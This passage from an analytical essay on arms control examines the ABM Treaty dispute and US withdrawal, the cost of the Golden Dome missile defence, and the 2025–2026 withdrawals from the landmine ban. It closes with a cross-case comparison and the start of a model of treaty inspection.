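The dispute was over how the treaty defined a missile defence. Article II describes it as a system to counter strategic missiles, "currently consisting of" interceptors, launchers and radars. Sofaer read this as a complete list, limited to the technology of 1972. On his reading, the treaty's main bans did not cover space lasers, and only Statement D applied to them. Supporters of the traditional reading replied that "currently" showed the list was only an example. They held that the article on testing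 covered every space-based system, however it worked. The Christian Science Monitor's *ABM Treaty excerpts* quotes that article, which forbids the parties to "develop, test, or deploy" such systems or their components. On the traditional reading, Statement D applied only to new kinds of fixed land-based defence, which a party could test but not deploy without an amendment.

The traditional reading was the better one. The purpose given at the start of Statement D is to ensure that the parties keep their promise not to deploy defences beyond the permitted ones, and it would be strange for it to open a large gap in the treaty. Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation, rejected the new interpretation. Senator Sam Nunn studied the record of the ratification debate and concluded in 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the traditional reading to the Senate. Sofaer's side could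 point to ambiguities in the negotiating record and to evidence that Soviet diplomats had resisted clear limits on future technology, but neither explains why the Senate had been told something different.

Reagan maintained that the broad reading was legally correct but said the programme would follow the traditional one for the time being. Congress then refused to fund tests that went beyond the traditional reading, and in 1993 the Clinton administration formally returned to it.

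SDI might have tested the treaty severely, but the technology never became good enough. Paul Nitze, a senior arms-control adviser to Reagan, said in 1985 that a defence must be able to survive attack and must cost less to expand than the missiles needed to overcome it. A panel of the American Physical Society reported in 1987 that the power and beam quality of directed-energy weapons would have to improve at least a hundredfold. According to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Estimated To Cost $1.2 Trillion, New Report Reveals* (2026), the Clinton administration ended SDI ten years after its announcement, by which time it had cost $30 billion, though research on smaller defences continued under another name.

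Soviet leaders nevertheless tried hard to contain the programme. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev discussed abolishing their nuclear weapons, but the talks failed because Gorbachev wanted to confine SDI to laboratories for ten years and Reagan refused. Gorbachev's scientists had told him that the Soviet Union could counter a space shield fairly cheaply. His insistence suggests he still feared what American research might produce, or at least what an arms race in space would cost.

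### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

While the United States argued about how to interpret the treaty, the Soviet Union was breaking one of its clearest rules. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing north-east across Soviet territory.

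Soviet officials claimed that the Krasnoyarsk radar would track satellites, which the treaty permitted. The Reagan administration called it a violation. Under instructions reproduced in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988*, the American delegation to a review of the treaty was to seek Soviet agreement to dismantle the radar and another installation at Gomel. In October 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and the Soviet Union took it down.

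The radar was probably meant to fill a gap in the early-warning network, though some Americans had feared it was part of a secret plan for a nationwide defence. Soviet planners chose the site because a legal one in the far north would have been harder and more expensive to build on. The violation was therefore deliberate but of modest military importance. It also turned out better for the United States than Soviet cheating on biological weapons had. The United States found the radar before it was finished, had a specific rule to cite, and got it removed without leaving the treaty.

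### The demand for a defence against small arsenals

The collapse of the Soviet Union made a massive attack less likely, and American politicians became more concerned about a few missiles from a hostile state such as North Korea, Iran or Iraq. Iraq had fired short-range missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia during the 1991 Gulf War. A defence of the whole United States against even a handful of long-range missiles would still have violated the ABM Treaty, regardless of how well it worked.

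In 1995 American intelligence agencies estimated that no new country would be able to threaten the contiguous United States with a long-range missile for 15 years. Republicans in Congress distrusted this estimate and created a commission under Donald Rumsfeld, a former defence secretary, to examine the threat. It reported in July 1998 that North Korea and Iran could acquire long-range missiles within about five years of deciding to do so, and that the United States might have little or no warning. The commission examined what these countries could do rather than what they were likely to do, which tends to produce shorter estimates. On 31 August North Korea launched a three-stage rocket over Japan. The last stage failed, but the launch made the commission's warning far more persuasive.

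Congress passed the National Missile Defense Act by large majorities in 1999, and Clinton signed it in July. The act made it American policy to deploy an effective defence against limited attack "as soon as is technologically possible". Neither party now wanted to oppose missile defence openly, although the act set no date for deployment and many Democrats were reassured that deployment depended on the technology.

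The technology had improved since Safeguard. The new interceptors carried no nuclear warhead and were meant to destroy their target by hitting it, so they would not blind the defender's own radars. They were unreliable, however, with one hitting its target in October 1999 but tests in January and July 2000 failing. Physicists and engineers working with the Union of Concerned Scientists also argued that any country able to build an ICBM could add simple decoys, for instance by hiding the warhead inside one of many balloons.

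*Official Projections of NMD Costs Rise by Billions* (Boese, 2000) reported that new government estimates of the cost of national missile defence were nearly three to five times the $12.7 billion the Pentagon usually cited, partly because they covered longer periods and larger systems. Clinton tried to persuade Russia to amend the treaty so that it would permit a limited defence, but Russia refused. In September 2000 he left the deployment decision to his successor.

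On 13 December 2001, George W. Bush gave Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine the six months' notice required to withdraw from the treaty, citing the danger from terrorists and hostile states with missiles. During the notice period, the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a ground-based system would cost $23 billion to $64 billion up to 2015, depending on the number of interceptors (Boese, *Congressional Budget Office Projects Missile Defense Costs*). The United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002 and a few days later broke ground on a site in Alaska that the treaty would have prohibited.

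Two more interceptors had hit their targets in 2001, but the tests were simple and nobody had shown that the system would work against decoys. Bush withdrew because he expected missile defence to become valuable later, and because the enemy he had in mind had few missiles. The treaty made no exception for such an enemy. The superpowers had written it with attacks of a thousand or more warheads in mind, and the rules that kept them from threatening each other's deterrent also kept the United States from defending itself against North Korea.

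Withdrawing from the treaty had few adverse consequences for the United States at the time. President Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia had a weak economy and wanted better relations after the attacks of September 2001, and the two countries signed another treaty reducing their nuclear forces in May 2002. Russia did abandon START II, which would have banned multiple warheads on its land-based missiles but had never taken effect.

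Some of the harmful effects of the withdrawal came later. The Congressional Research Service reports that Russia sought legally binding guarantees that American defences would not be directed against its forces, and did not get them. In 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to get past missile defences. Russia might have built some of them anyway, so they cannot all be blamed on the withdrawal.

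The treaty's history partly supports critics of arms control such as Dodge, who predict that restraint will end once a party wants the forbidden weapon. They also expect America's adversaries to abandon agreements first, but the United States was the party that withdrew from this one. The Soviet Union had violated the treaty earlier and then returned to compliance.

### Golden Dome

The missile defence system that the United States built after the treaty ended has stayed small. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* counts 44 long-range interceptors in Alaska and California, in service since 2004, and says that even a moderate attack would overwhelm them. The interceptors have hit their targets in a little over half of their intercept tests.

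For two decades this suited official policy, which was to defend against small states and rely on nuclear retaliation to deter Russia and China. President Trump changed the aim on 27 January 2025, when he ordered a defence against "any foreign aerial attack on the Homeland", including attacks by countries with large arsenals. The plan, which he soon renamed Golden Dome, includes interceptors in orbit. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) notes that existing law still made it US policy to rely on nuclear deterrence against large Russian and Chinese attacks, and that both houses of Congress were considering bills to change it.

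Trump said in May 2025 that the system would cost $175 billion and be ready before he left office. MeriTalk's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years* reports that the Pentagon's estimate has since risen to $185 billion and the completion date has moved to 2035. In May 2026 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a system with roughly the capabilities in Trump's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says the office's estimate is for a different system from the one he is building. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that the Pentagon refused the office's requests for briefings, which might have resolved the disagreement.

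The most expensive part of the estimate, the space-based interceptors, provides a real cost comparison alongside the invented one. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office assumed 7,800 satellites, enough to engage ten ICBMs launched almost together. So many are needed because an interceptor must reach a missile within the three to five minutes that the missile's engines burn, and at any moment most satellites are over the wrong part of the Earth. The satellites must also orbit so low that atmospheric drag brings them down after about five years. The first 7,800 would cost about $172 billion at $22 million each, and replacing them would bring the total to about $720 billion over 20 years.

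That is $72 billion for each of the ten missiles. If an enemy added an eleventh to the same launch, the defender would need roughly 780 more satellites. If the missile and its silo cost the enemy $500 million, a deliberately high guess, the cost-exchange ratio would be about 144 to 1. A rich country might still pay this to stop a small attack by North Korea, but it could not afford to match Russia or China at that rate. The Congressional Budget Office says that its $1.2 trillion system could not fully counter a large attack by either.

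Guetlein's plans are more modest than Trump's order. In September 2026 he said that the first stage, due by 2028, would combine existing equipment to protect against attacks by small states and against "decapitation", a surprise strike on national leaders. New technologies such as lasers would follow by 2035. For now, the project is therefore another attempt to stop about ten warheads, rather than the promised defence against thousands.

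Companies are competing to build the orbital interceptors. Guetlein said in August that 12 contractors had passed ground tests at the first milestone. Bloomberg reported that by the end of November the Pentagon had removed five companies from parts of the competition because of poor results at that milestone (relayed in CNA's *SpaceX, others cut from Golden Dome software contracts, Bloomberg News reports*). SpaceX was dropped from the software work but remained in the hardware work. Flight tests are due to begin in 2027.

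Congress provided more than $24 billion for missile defence in 2025, but it has become more cautious. The administration asked for about $17.5 billion for Golden Dome in 2027, nearly all of it through a special budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the Senate's draft spending bill offers $9.4 billion through the normal process. According to *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill* (Lawrence, 2026), the Republican-led committee thinks relying on the special procedure "threatens" the programme's success. The committee therefore objects partly to how the system would be funded, and its objection does not show that Republicans have stopped wanting one.

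### Better technology or stronger demand

Missile defence has improved a great deal since 1972. Interceptors can hit a warhead directly, satellites can follow a missile from launch, and sending equipment into orbit costs a small fraction of what it did in the 1980s. Guetlein says all the technology for Golden Dome already exists. He has been more careful about the orbital interceptors. He told Congress that he does not know whether he can build them affordably in large numbers, and that they will not go into production if he cannot. This condition is close to the test Nitze proposed in 1985.

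Most physicists who have studied the problem publicly are doubtful. *There's Not Enough Money in the World for Trump's Golden Dome* (Wilkins 2026) cites a 2025 American Physical Society panel report, which found that stopping one modern solid-fuel ICBM could take at least 1,600 orbital interceptors, about twice the Congressional Budget Office's estimate per missile. Solid fuel burns faster, which leaves less time to reach the missile, so the interceptors must orbit closer together. Wilkins multiplies the 1,600 by some 750 Russian and Chinese missiles to reach 1.2 million interceptors. This total is probably too high, because satellites over Russia and those over China could engage different parts of the attack, but a much smaller number would still be unaffordable.

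The panel also found that the problem of decoys remains largely unsolved for the interceptors in Alaska and California, which would hit warheads as they coast through space. Frederick Lamb and Laura Grego, two physicists involved in this debate, estimate that the United States has spent about $500 billion on ballistic missile defence over seven decades. The Cato Institute's *Senate Decreases Golden Dome Funds in Recent Appropriations*, which opposes the programme, cites their figure and concludes that there is little to show for the money. That conclusion is fair for defence against ICBMs but too harsh for defences against short-range missiles, which have shot down many in recent wars.

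The political demand for missile defence has changed more than the technology. In 2001 the demand arose from a new and much smaller opponent, against which even a mediocre system might be worth having. The 2025 order is harder to explain this way, because it returned to the large arsenals that had defeated every earlier plan, and Russian and Chinese forces are becoming harder to stop. CSIS's *Does the Golden Dome Create Strategic Instability or an Opportunity* defends the programme, combined with modern nuclear weapons, as a reasonable response to these forces. A greater threat does increase the need for a defence, but the attacker's extra missiles also make defending harder.

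Russia and China do not assume that Golden Dome will fail. *China, Russia Sharpen ‘Golden Dome’ Missile Defense Critique* (Liang, 2025) reports that in a joint statement in May 2025 they accused Washington of seeking the ability to strike first. CSIS's *Golden Dome for America* describes two Chinese scholars who see the plan as a fundamental break with the earlier American focus on small hostile states. Both governments have propaganda reasons to exaggerate, but a shield that stopped only ten or twenty missiles could still matter to a country that feared losing most of its missiles in a first strike. China has more reason for that fear than Russia because it has fewer warheads, and it is already adding to its arsenal.

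## The landmine ban and the withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

The United States left the ABM Treaty because it wanted a defence against a new enemy. Five European countries left the treaty banning anti-personnel mines after Russia invaded Ukraine and became a danger to them again. They wanted every weapon that might slow a Russian army.

An anti-personnel mine explodes when a person treads on it, touches it or comes close. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997, or Ottawa treaty, forbids its parties to use, make, stockpile or transfer these mines, and requires them to destroy their stocks and clear mined land. It does not cover anti-tank mines or charges that a soldier sets off by hand. Denmark, for example, kept its Claymore mines, which throw metal fragments in one direction, but replaced their tripwires with electric detonators, according to the Meeting of the States Parties' *Siem Reap Angkor* (2025),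 a progress report on the treaty.

### What armies expected from mines

Cold War armies planned to lay belts of mines that would slow an attacker and steer him towards their guns. They relied mainly on anti-tank mines for this, and laid anti-personnel mines among them so that enemy engineers could not simply walk up and lift the anti-tank mines by hand. In Korea, where the attackers were mostly infantry, anti-personnel mines were the main type.

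The end of the Cold War removed the threat of a Soviet attack, and the 1991 Gulf War made minefields look weak. Iraq laid an estimated 9 million mines in Kuwait. American planners expected to need 18 hours to break through the Iraqi positions, but the 1st Infantry Division did it in two. Meanwhile, cheap mines laid during the wars in Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan were killing or injuring civilians long after the fighting had moved on. These figures come from the ICRC's *Anti-personnel Landmines* (1996), the most influential study of the mines' military value.

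### The Red Cross study

In January 1994, military experts from various governments unanimously told the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that there was no workable alternative to landmines. The ICRC called for a ban the next month, but talks on stricter rules made little progress because defence ministries insisted that the mines were valuable. Neither side had published much evidence, so the ICRC commissioned a study from Patrick Blagden, a retired British brigadier who had advised the United Nations on mine clearance.

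Blagden's study covered 26 conflicts, from the Second World War to the 1995 war between Ecuador and Peru. It drew on a military historian's search of major libraries, officers' accounts and Blagden's own observations. He found no conflict in which anti-personnel mines had played a major part in deciding the outcome. He concluded that they had, at best, "a marginal tactical value" under demanding conditions.

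To be effective, a minefield mainly needed soldiers who watched it and could fire on anyone crossing. Rhodesia laid minefields along 766 kilometres of its borders but could not keep watch over them, and guerrillas with shovels crossed a belt 25 metres wide in about two hours. In 1988 South Africa dropped a plan for a 30-kilometre minefield in Namibia, partly because its engineers estimated that an enemy could drive around it in half an hour. Mines also harmed the armies that laid them. Chinese troops in Korea dug up United Nations mines to reuse, and many of the mines that killed Americans in Vietnam were probably American.

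Blagden's test was hard to pass because very few weapons decide a war by themselves. A mine that delays an assault for an hour may be worth laying even if the war ends the same way. The US Army claimed that mines saved its soldiers' lives and let a smaller force do more. Blagden acknowledged that historians had rarely recorded what anti-personnel mines did in battle, so the lack of records is poor evidence that the mines did nothing.

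The ICRC had also taken its position two years before the study appeared. Eight officers agreed on the conclusions at a meeting in Geneva, and by August 1997 a total of 55 officers from 19 countries had endorsed them. Twelve were from Peru, and none were from the United States, Russia or China. The list proves that respectable officers doubted the value of the mines, but it isn't evidence of what most officers thought.

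Blagden cites a 1994 study for the Pentagon in which the Institute for Defense Analyses made a narrower claim that has held up better. The institute found anti-personnel mines much less useful than anti-tank mines, but said they could be very useful to a defender if the enemy got close, its infantry attacked on foot, and its infantry and armour moved separately. It doubted that future wars would be like this.

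### From the study to the treaty

The study let campaigners cite military officers. *Mine ban a fight of "human compassion"*, a 1996 comment piece in the Phnom Penh Post, said senior officers from 18 countries agreed that the mines had limited military value. Governments could now support a ban without seeming to put their own soldiers at risk.

The judgement that landmines had little military value helped cause the ban, but public pressure came first. Blagden reports that political pressure led Austria, Belgium, Canada, the Philippines and Switzerland to review the mines' military value, and that all five then gave them up or suspended their use. Nixon's review of biological weapons had begun in much the same way.

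Canada then moved the negotiations out of the United Nations forum, where any government could block agreement, and invited states that wanted a complete ban to write one. More than 120 states signed the treaty in December 1997, and it entered into force in 1999. This procedure produced a strict treaty, but the states that most valued the mines did not have to accept it.

The United States had asked for an exception for Korea and for anti-personnel mines packed together with anti-tank mines. The other governments refused, and President Clinton did not sign. Russia said in 2017 that it might join one day but still faced technical, organisational and financial problems. China says it accepts the treaty's principles. India, Pakistan, Iran and Israel argue more openly that they need mines to protect their borders, and South Korea cites the security situation on the peninsula.

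Past experience counts against some of these claims. Blagden found that border minefields were poor at stopping infiltrators, and an Indian general told the ICRC that India had chosen not to lay anti-personnel mines against infiltration along its border with Pakistan in peacetime. But stopping an invading army is a different problem from stopping guerrillas, so a government that fears invasion has less reason to be persuaded by Rhodesia's experience.

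In 2004 ten officers, including some from Ukraine and the United States, reviewed the study and reaffirmed it. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel landmines, Friend or Foe?*, they thought the use of anti-personnel mines was "not justifiable under any circumstances".

### What the war in Ukraine showed

Blagden had dismissed Finland's case for keeping the mines. He expected any invader from the east to come mostly in armoured vehicles, with modern equipment for breaching minefields, but the war in Ukraine did not follow this pattern.

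In the summer of 2023, Ukrainian brigades attacked with Western tanks and breaching vehicles and stalled in deep Russian minefields covered by drones, artillery and helicopters. Ukraine then sent small groups forward on foot, with engineers clearing mines by hand. Blagden had thought this unlikely in armoured warfare, but it is when anti-personnel mines best protect anti-tank mines. Russia also came to rely on infantry assaults. When the United States agreed in November 2024 to give Ukraine anti-personnel mines, its defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, explained that Russian forces were now leading their attacks with soldiers on foot. The war had met several of the conditions the Institute for Defense Analyses had thought improbable.

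Drones also make minefields easier to use. They can watch a minefield around the clock, which Rhodesia's army could not do, and they can drop mines behind enemy lines. Krone's *Landminen-NGO kritisiert Ukraine für Verteidigung* reports that Ukraine mines Russian supply routes.

It is much harder to say how much the anti-personnel mines achieved by themselves. The Russian minefields of 2023 also held large numbers of anti-tank mines, which the treaty allows and which did most of the damage to vehicles. The Nation (Thailand)'s *Global Landmine Casualties Reach Four-Year High Amid Conflict Surge* mentions analysts who thought Ukraine's use of mines could slow Russian advances, but that was a prediction. Drones that hunt individual soldiers now do part of the same job and may be a substitute. Anti-personnel mines have probably become moderately useful to an army defending a long front against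 infantry. That is more than Blagden conceded, but they are far from decisive.

Landmines have harmed civilians as badly as the ICRC feared. According to United Nations figures cited in Mediafax's *O armă interzisă de zeci de ani revine în Europa*, mines and other explosives affected about a quarter of Ukraine's territory in mid-2025, and clearing it would cost nearly $35 billion. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) reports that Russian forces scattered mines from commercial drones in and around Kherson, killing dozens of civilians and injuring hundreds.

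### The five withdrawals

A party may leave the treaty six months after giving notice. Human Rights Watch gives the dates of the five notices. Abramson (2026) confirms in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the three Baltic states completed their exits in December 2025. No other party had left by late November 2026.

| Country | Notice | Exit took effect | Reported plans for mines |
|---|---|---|---|
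| Estonia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | None reported |
| Latvia | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to develop or acquire them |
| Lithuania | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 | Intends to produce and buy them |
| Finland | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 | One million, with production from 2028 |
| Poland | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 | Almost 15 million from Polish makers |

All five governments cited Russia as a reason to withdraw. In a joint statement in March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states said that the threat from Russia and Belarus had grown and that their forces needed more freedom to choose weapons. Latvia's foreign minister repeated the argument about choice of weapons. Lithuania linked its decision to fortifying its eastern border, and Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, said he wanted to be able to mine his country's eastern border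 quickly. Finland's military commander had pointed to Russia's use of massed infantry in Ukraine. Estonia's defence minister stressed solidarity with its neighbours and said the country had no plans to acquire the mines.

Finland's argument is the clearest sign that a country withdrew because the mines' military value had risen, since it concerned what the mines could do against the way Russia fights. Estonia's argument is closer to a political signal. Finland and Poland also joined late, both in 2012, which suggests that they were less sure than most members that the mines were useless. Lithuania had already left the treaty banning cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs, in March 2025 for similar reasons.

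These governments were also getting little in return for their restraint. Russia, the threat that worried them most, had never joined the treaty, so in the condition for accepting a ban, s was close to zero for that threat. They had accepted this while v was also low. Once v rose, their main reasons to stay were the political damage from leaving and the risk to their own civilians.

American policy has also moved towards using mines again. In 2022 President Biden promised not to make, transfer or use anti-personnel mines except in connection with the Korean Peninsula, but two years later he sent some to Ukraine. The Trump administration reversed the limits in 2025. According to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, researchers found visual evidence that American forces may have dropped anti-vehicle mines in or near populated parts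 of Iran in March 2026. The treaty does not forbid even its members to use anti-vehicle mines, but the system, called GATOR, can also carry anti-personnel ones.

### Ukraine's attempted suspension

Ukraine could not leave as its neighbours did, because a party that is at war when its six-month notice period ends remains bound until the war ends. Ukraine announced on 29 June 2025 that it would withdraw, but in July it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty while the war lasted. Roman Kostenko, a senior Ukrainian lawmaker, said that his country could not stay bound by rules that did not restrict its enemy.

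The campaigners who publish the annual *Landmine Monitor* reject the suspension. In UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), they argued that the treaty bans mines "under any circumstances", a phrase its drafters took from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and that it plainly applies in wartime. Several member states filed objections. The legal case against Ukraine is strong, because a party that could suspend the treaty during a war would not need to withdraw, and the withdrawal clause's wartime rule would restrain nobody.

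The rule did not keep Ukraine from using mines. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine acquired, produced and laid new ones, including drone-delivered types. It had also never finished destroying its old stock and still held about 3.4 million mines. For countries near Russia, the rule may have encouraged early withdrawal, since a state that waited until it was attacked could no longer have left legally.

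### What held and what did not

The argument that the ban failed rests on the states that came to need mines. Five of the six NATO members that border Russia have left the treaty, and Ukraine, which Russia invaded, violated it. On this view, the earlier compliance of countries at peace is weak evidence that the ban worked.

The treaty can also be judged by the 162 states that remain in it. Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, said in The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) that the withdrawals "do not define the treaty". Ninety-four countries have together destroyed more than 55 million mines, and all but five of the remaining parties report having no stockpile. The annual number of people killed or injured by mines and other abandoned explosives fell from about 25,000 in 1999 to 6,929 in 2025, although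 the latest figure was the highest since 2020. The end of several wars and years of clearance work also contributed to the fall.

Almost all the member states that faced no renewed threat of invasion have stayed in the treaty, but most of them gave up little by staying. Governments at war with insurgents provide better evidence. Armed groups laid mines in Colombia, Mali and Burkina Faso, which are all parties, but Human Rights Watch does not list those countries' governments among the recent users. There are unconfirmed allegations that Cambodia, another party, laid mines along its border with Thailand.

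Campaigners often cite Lebanon, which joined the treaty on 1 May 2026, during an armed conflict. Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026) calls this a sign of the treaty's importance. The commitment was real, but Lebanon gave up fairly little by making it, because it had never produced the mines and its army already said that it did not use them.

The ban has also slowed the return to mines in the states that left it. Human Rights Watch lists none of the five among the users of mines in 2025 and 2026. Finland destroyed about a million mines after joining and must now build production from scratch, and Polish production was due to begin at the end of 2026 at the earliest. These delays give the countries time to reconsider, though Poland's order suggests it does not intend to.

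Norway is the only NATO member bordering Russia that stayed in the treaty. Its government said that leaving would weaken the stigma against the mines. But Norway probably needed the mines less than Finland or Poland did, because its border with Russia is only about 200 kilometres long and lies in the far north, where an invader would have few roads.

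## Comparing the cases

Finland and Norway both border Russia and both joined the landmine treaty, but only Finland left it. In the other cases, too, governments under the same rules behaved differently from one another. The table therefore lists each agreement's legal outcome separately from what governments did.

| Weapon | Why its value was low | Who judged it so | What else drove the agreement | What later raised the value | Legal outcome | Behaviour |
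|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs from balloons | Balloons could not steer | Military delegates at The Hague, 1899 | Public hopes for disarmament | Airships and aeroplanes | Expired; France and Germany refused to renew | Bombing from aircraft from 1911 |
| Biological weapons | Slow and unpredictable, with nuclear weapons as a substitute | Nixon's officials, 1969 | Protest, credit at home, protection of chemical weapons | Genetic engineering, in Soviet eyes | No party has left | Huge Soviet violation; no sign of a new American arsenal |
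| Nuclear tests | Proven warheads, no new designs wanted | Clinton and the JASON panel, 1993–1995 | Non-proliferation diplomacy, money for the laboratories | New warheads, China's larger arsenal | Never in force; Russia revoked its ratification | No confirmed test since 1998 except North Korea's |
| Missile defence | Cheap countermeasures to defence against a large attack | McNamara, Nixon, independent physicists | Fear of the other side's defences, cost | Small hostile arsenals | The United States withdrew in 2002 | One serious Soviet violation, later corrected; new American defences after 2002 |
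| Anti-personnel mines | Marginal effect in battle, little fear of invasion | The Red Cross study and some officers | Campaign over civilian injuries | Russian infantry attacks in Ukraine | Five states withdrew; about 162 remain | Ukraine lays mines; Poland and Finland plan to buy them |

### Violation, exit and expiry

A government that wants a forbidden weapon can break the agreement, leave it or wait for it to run out. The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention in secret. According to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026), Ukraine lays mines openly and says it has suspended the landmine treaty, although Canada, the United Nations and legal experts say the treaty does not allow suspension. The United States in 2001 and the five European states in 2025 gave the notice of withdrawal their treaties required. France, Germany and Russia only had to let the balloon ban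 lapse.

Secret violation is the most dangerous of these for other governments. A withdrawal gives them months to prepare, while a hidden programme can leave them without vaccines or defences they would otherwise have bought.

A known violation does not always end an agreement. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that the superpowers began negotiating new treaties in the 1980s while the United States was still accusing the Soviet Union of breaking the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and SALT II, the 1979 agreement on long-range nuclear forces. The ABM Treaty survived these accusations, but President Reagan stopped observing the SALT II limits in 1986 and gave Soviet violations as a reason, so the paper's claim that neither agreement collapsed is right only for the ABM Treaty.

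A state that leaves an agreement also does not necessarily acquire the weapon. Russia revoked its ratification of the test ban without testing. In October 2026 Tamar Gabelnick of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines wrote to world leaders that Poland and Finland could still decide not to produce, transfer or use mines, according to ABC Color's *Alertan sobre los planes de producción de minas antipersona* (2026).

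The landmine treaty suggests that Scharre and Lamberth go too far in concluding that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on whether it succeeds. Finland destroyed its stock because the treaty required it, and it expects to pay about €100 million for a million new mines. Helsinki Times' *Finland plans to buy one million landmines for €100 million* reports that Finland could buy from foreign makers, but that many of its defence partners are still bound by the treaty, which bars them from producing the mines. The law did not stop Finland from leaving, but it has made returning to mines slower and more expensive.

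### Whether low value makes restraint easier

Low military value makes restraint easier. The best evidence comes from governments that accepted a limit on one weapon while refusing to limit another that they valued more. In 1899 the Hague delegates gave up balloon bombing but kept submarines. In 1969 Nixon gave up biological weapons but kept nerve gas. In 1972 the superpowers restricted missile defences indefinitely, but they froze their offensive launchers for only five years and went on adding warheads. In each case the same officials made both decisions at about the same time, so differences in government or political climate cannot explain the contrast.

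The evidence that low military value leads to agreement is weaker for mines and nuclear tests. The campaign against mines began before most governments had reviewed the military value of these weapons, and the low estimate mainly made it safer for ministers to agree. The low value of nuclear testing helped Clinton accept a test ban, but it did not persuade the Senate.

In every case the governments that accepted the limit also had another motive. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, may help explain why they needed one. He argues that rivals negotiate seriously only when they think failing to agree will have serious consequences, and that it took the Cuban Missile Crisis to convince Cold War leaders of this. Governments give up less by limiting a weapon that hardly works, but they also have less urgent reason to limit it because it poses little danger. The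 1963 test ban fits Weisiger's account well. In 1899, 1969 and 1997 there was no comparable crisis, and the pressure came from public expectations, protesters and campaigners.

One government's low estimate also says little about its rival's, as the Soviet germ programme showed.

### Limits on weapons that states valued

States have also limited weapons they wanted. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy limited their battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers, when most admirals thought battleships decided wars at sea. For every five tons allowed to Britain or the United States, Japan was allowed three, and France and Italy 1.75 each. The governments wanted to avoid a ruinous building race, but *The Purposes of Arms Control* notes that Britain and the United States also used the ratio to preserve their advantage over Japan. Compliance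 was imperfect. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) records that two American carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, and that an Italian cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 per cent. Japan resented its ratio and let the treaty expire at the end of 1936.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Both governments had spent heavily on these missiles, but the Soviet Union badly wanted to remove the American ones in Western Europe, which could hit Soviet targets within minutes. By 2007 Russia was complaining that the treaty did not restrict China, and American strategists later raised the same concern. The United States accused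 Russia in 2014 of testing a forbidden missile and withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. Russia fired an intermediate-range missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, forbids its members to develop, make, hold or use chemical weapons, and has its own inspectors. Members declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agent, and the United States destroyed the last of the declared stocks in 2023. Syria joined in 2013 and went on using gas, but Egel and Vaynman note that this did not lead to many other violations. The convention is a weaker contrast than the naval and missile treaties, because chemical weapons had lost some of their value by the time it was ready. The superpowers had already agreed in 1990 to stop making them.

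Low military value is therefore not necessary for an agreement. The naval powers and the superpowers gave up weapons they valued because their rivals gave up similar ones, so a large s made up for a large v in the condition for accepting a ban. They also kept other means of fighting. The navies could still build cruisers, which the 1922 treaty did not limit in number, and the superpowers kept intermediate-range missiles on ships and aircraft.

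The agreements on less valuable weapons did not clearly last longer, either. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years and the ABM Treaty for nearly 30. The Washington treaty's limits lasted about 14 years, and the first balloon ban lasted five.

### Inspections that reveal too much

Some scholars think the main obstacle to arms control is inspection, not the weapon's value. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) models a state that could arm in secret and a rival that wants to be sure it does not. The rival needs enough access to catch cheating, but what its inspectors see may also help it attack. If no level of access would let the rival catch cheating without making the inspected state too vulnerable, the two cannot agree.

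The amount of access needed depends on how tempting it is to cheat. In a simplified form of their condition, which ignores the discount on future gains, a state keeps the agreement if

(a + d(1 − a)) × L ≥ aG − m

where a is the chance that a secret programme succeeds in a given period, d the chance that the rival detects a programme that has not yet succeeded, L the most that the agreement can offer the state for complying, G what the state would gain from having the weapon instead of being caught, and m the cost of the programme. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, because the rival learns of the programme either by detecting it or when the weapon appears.

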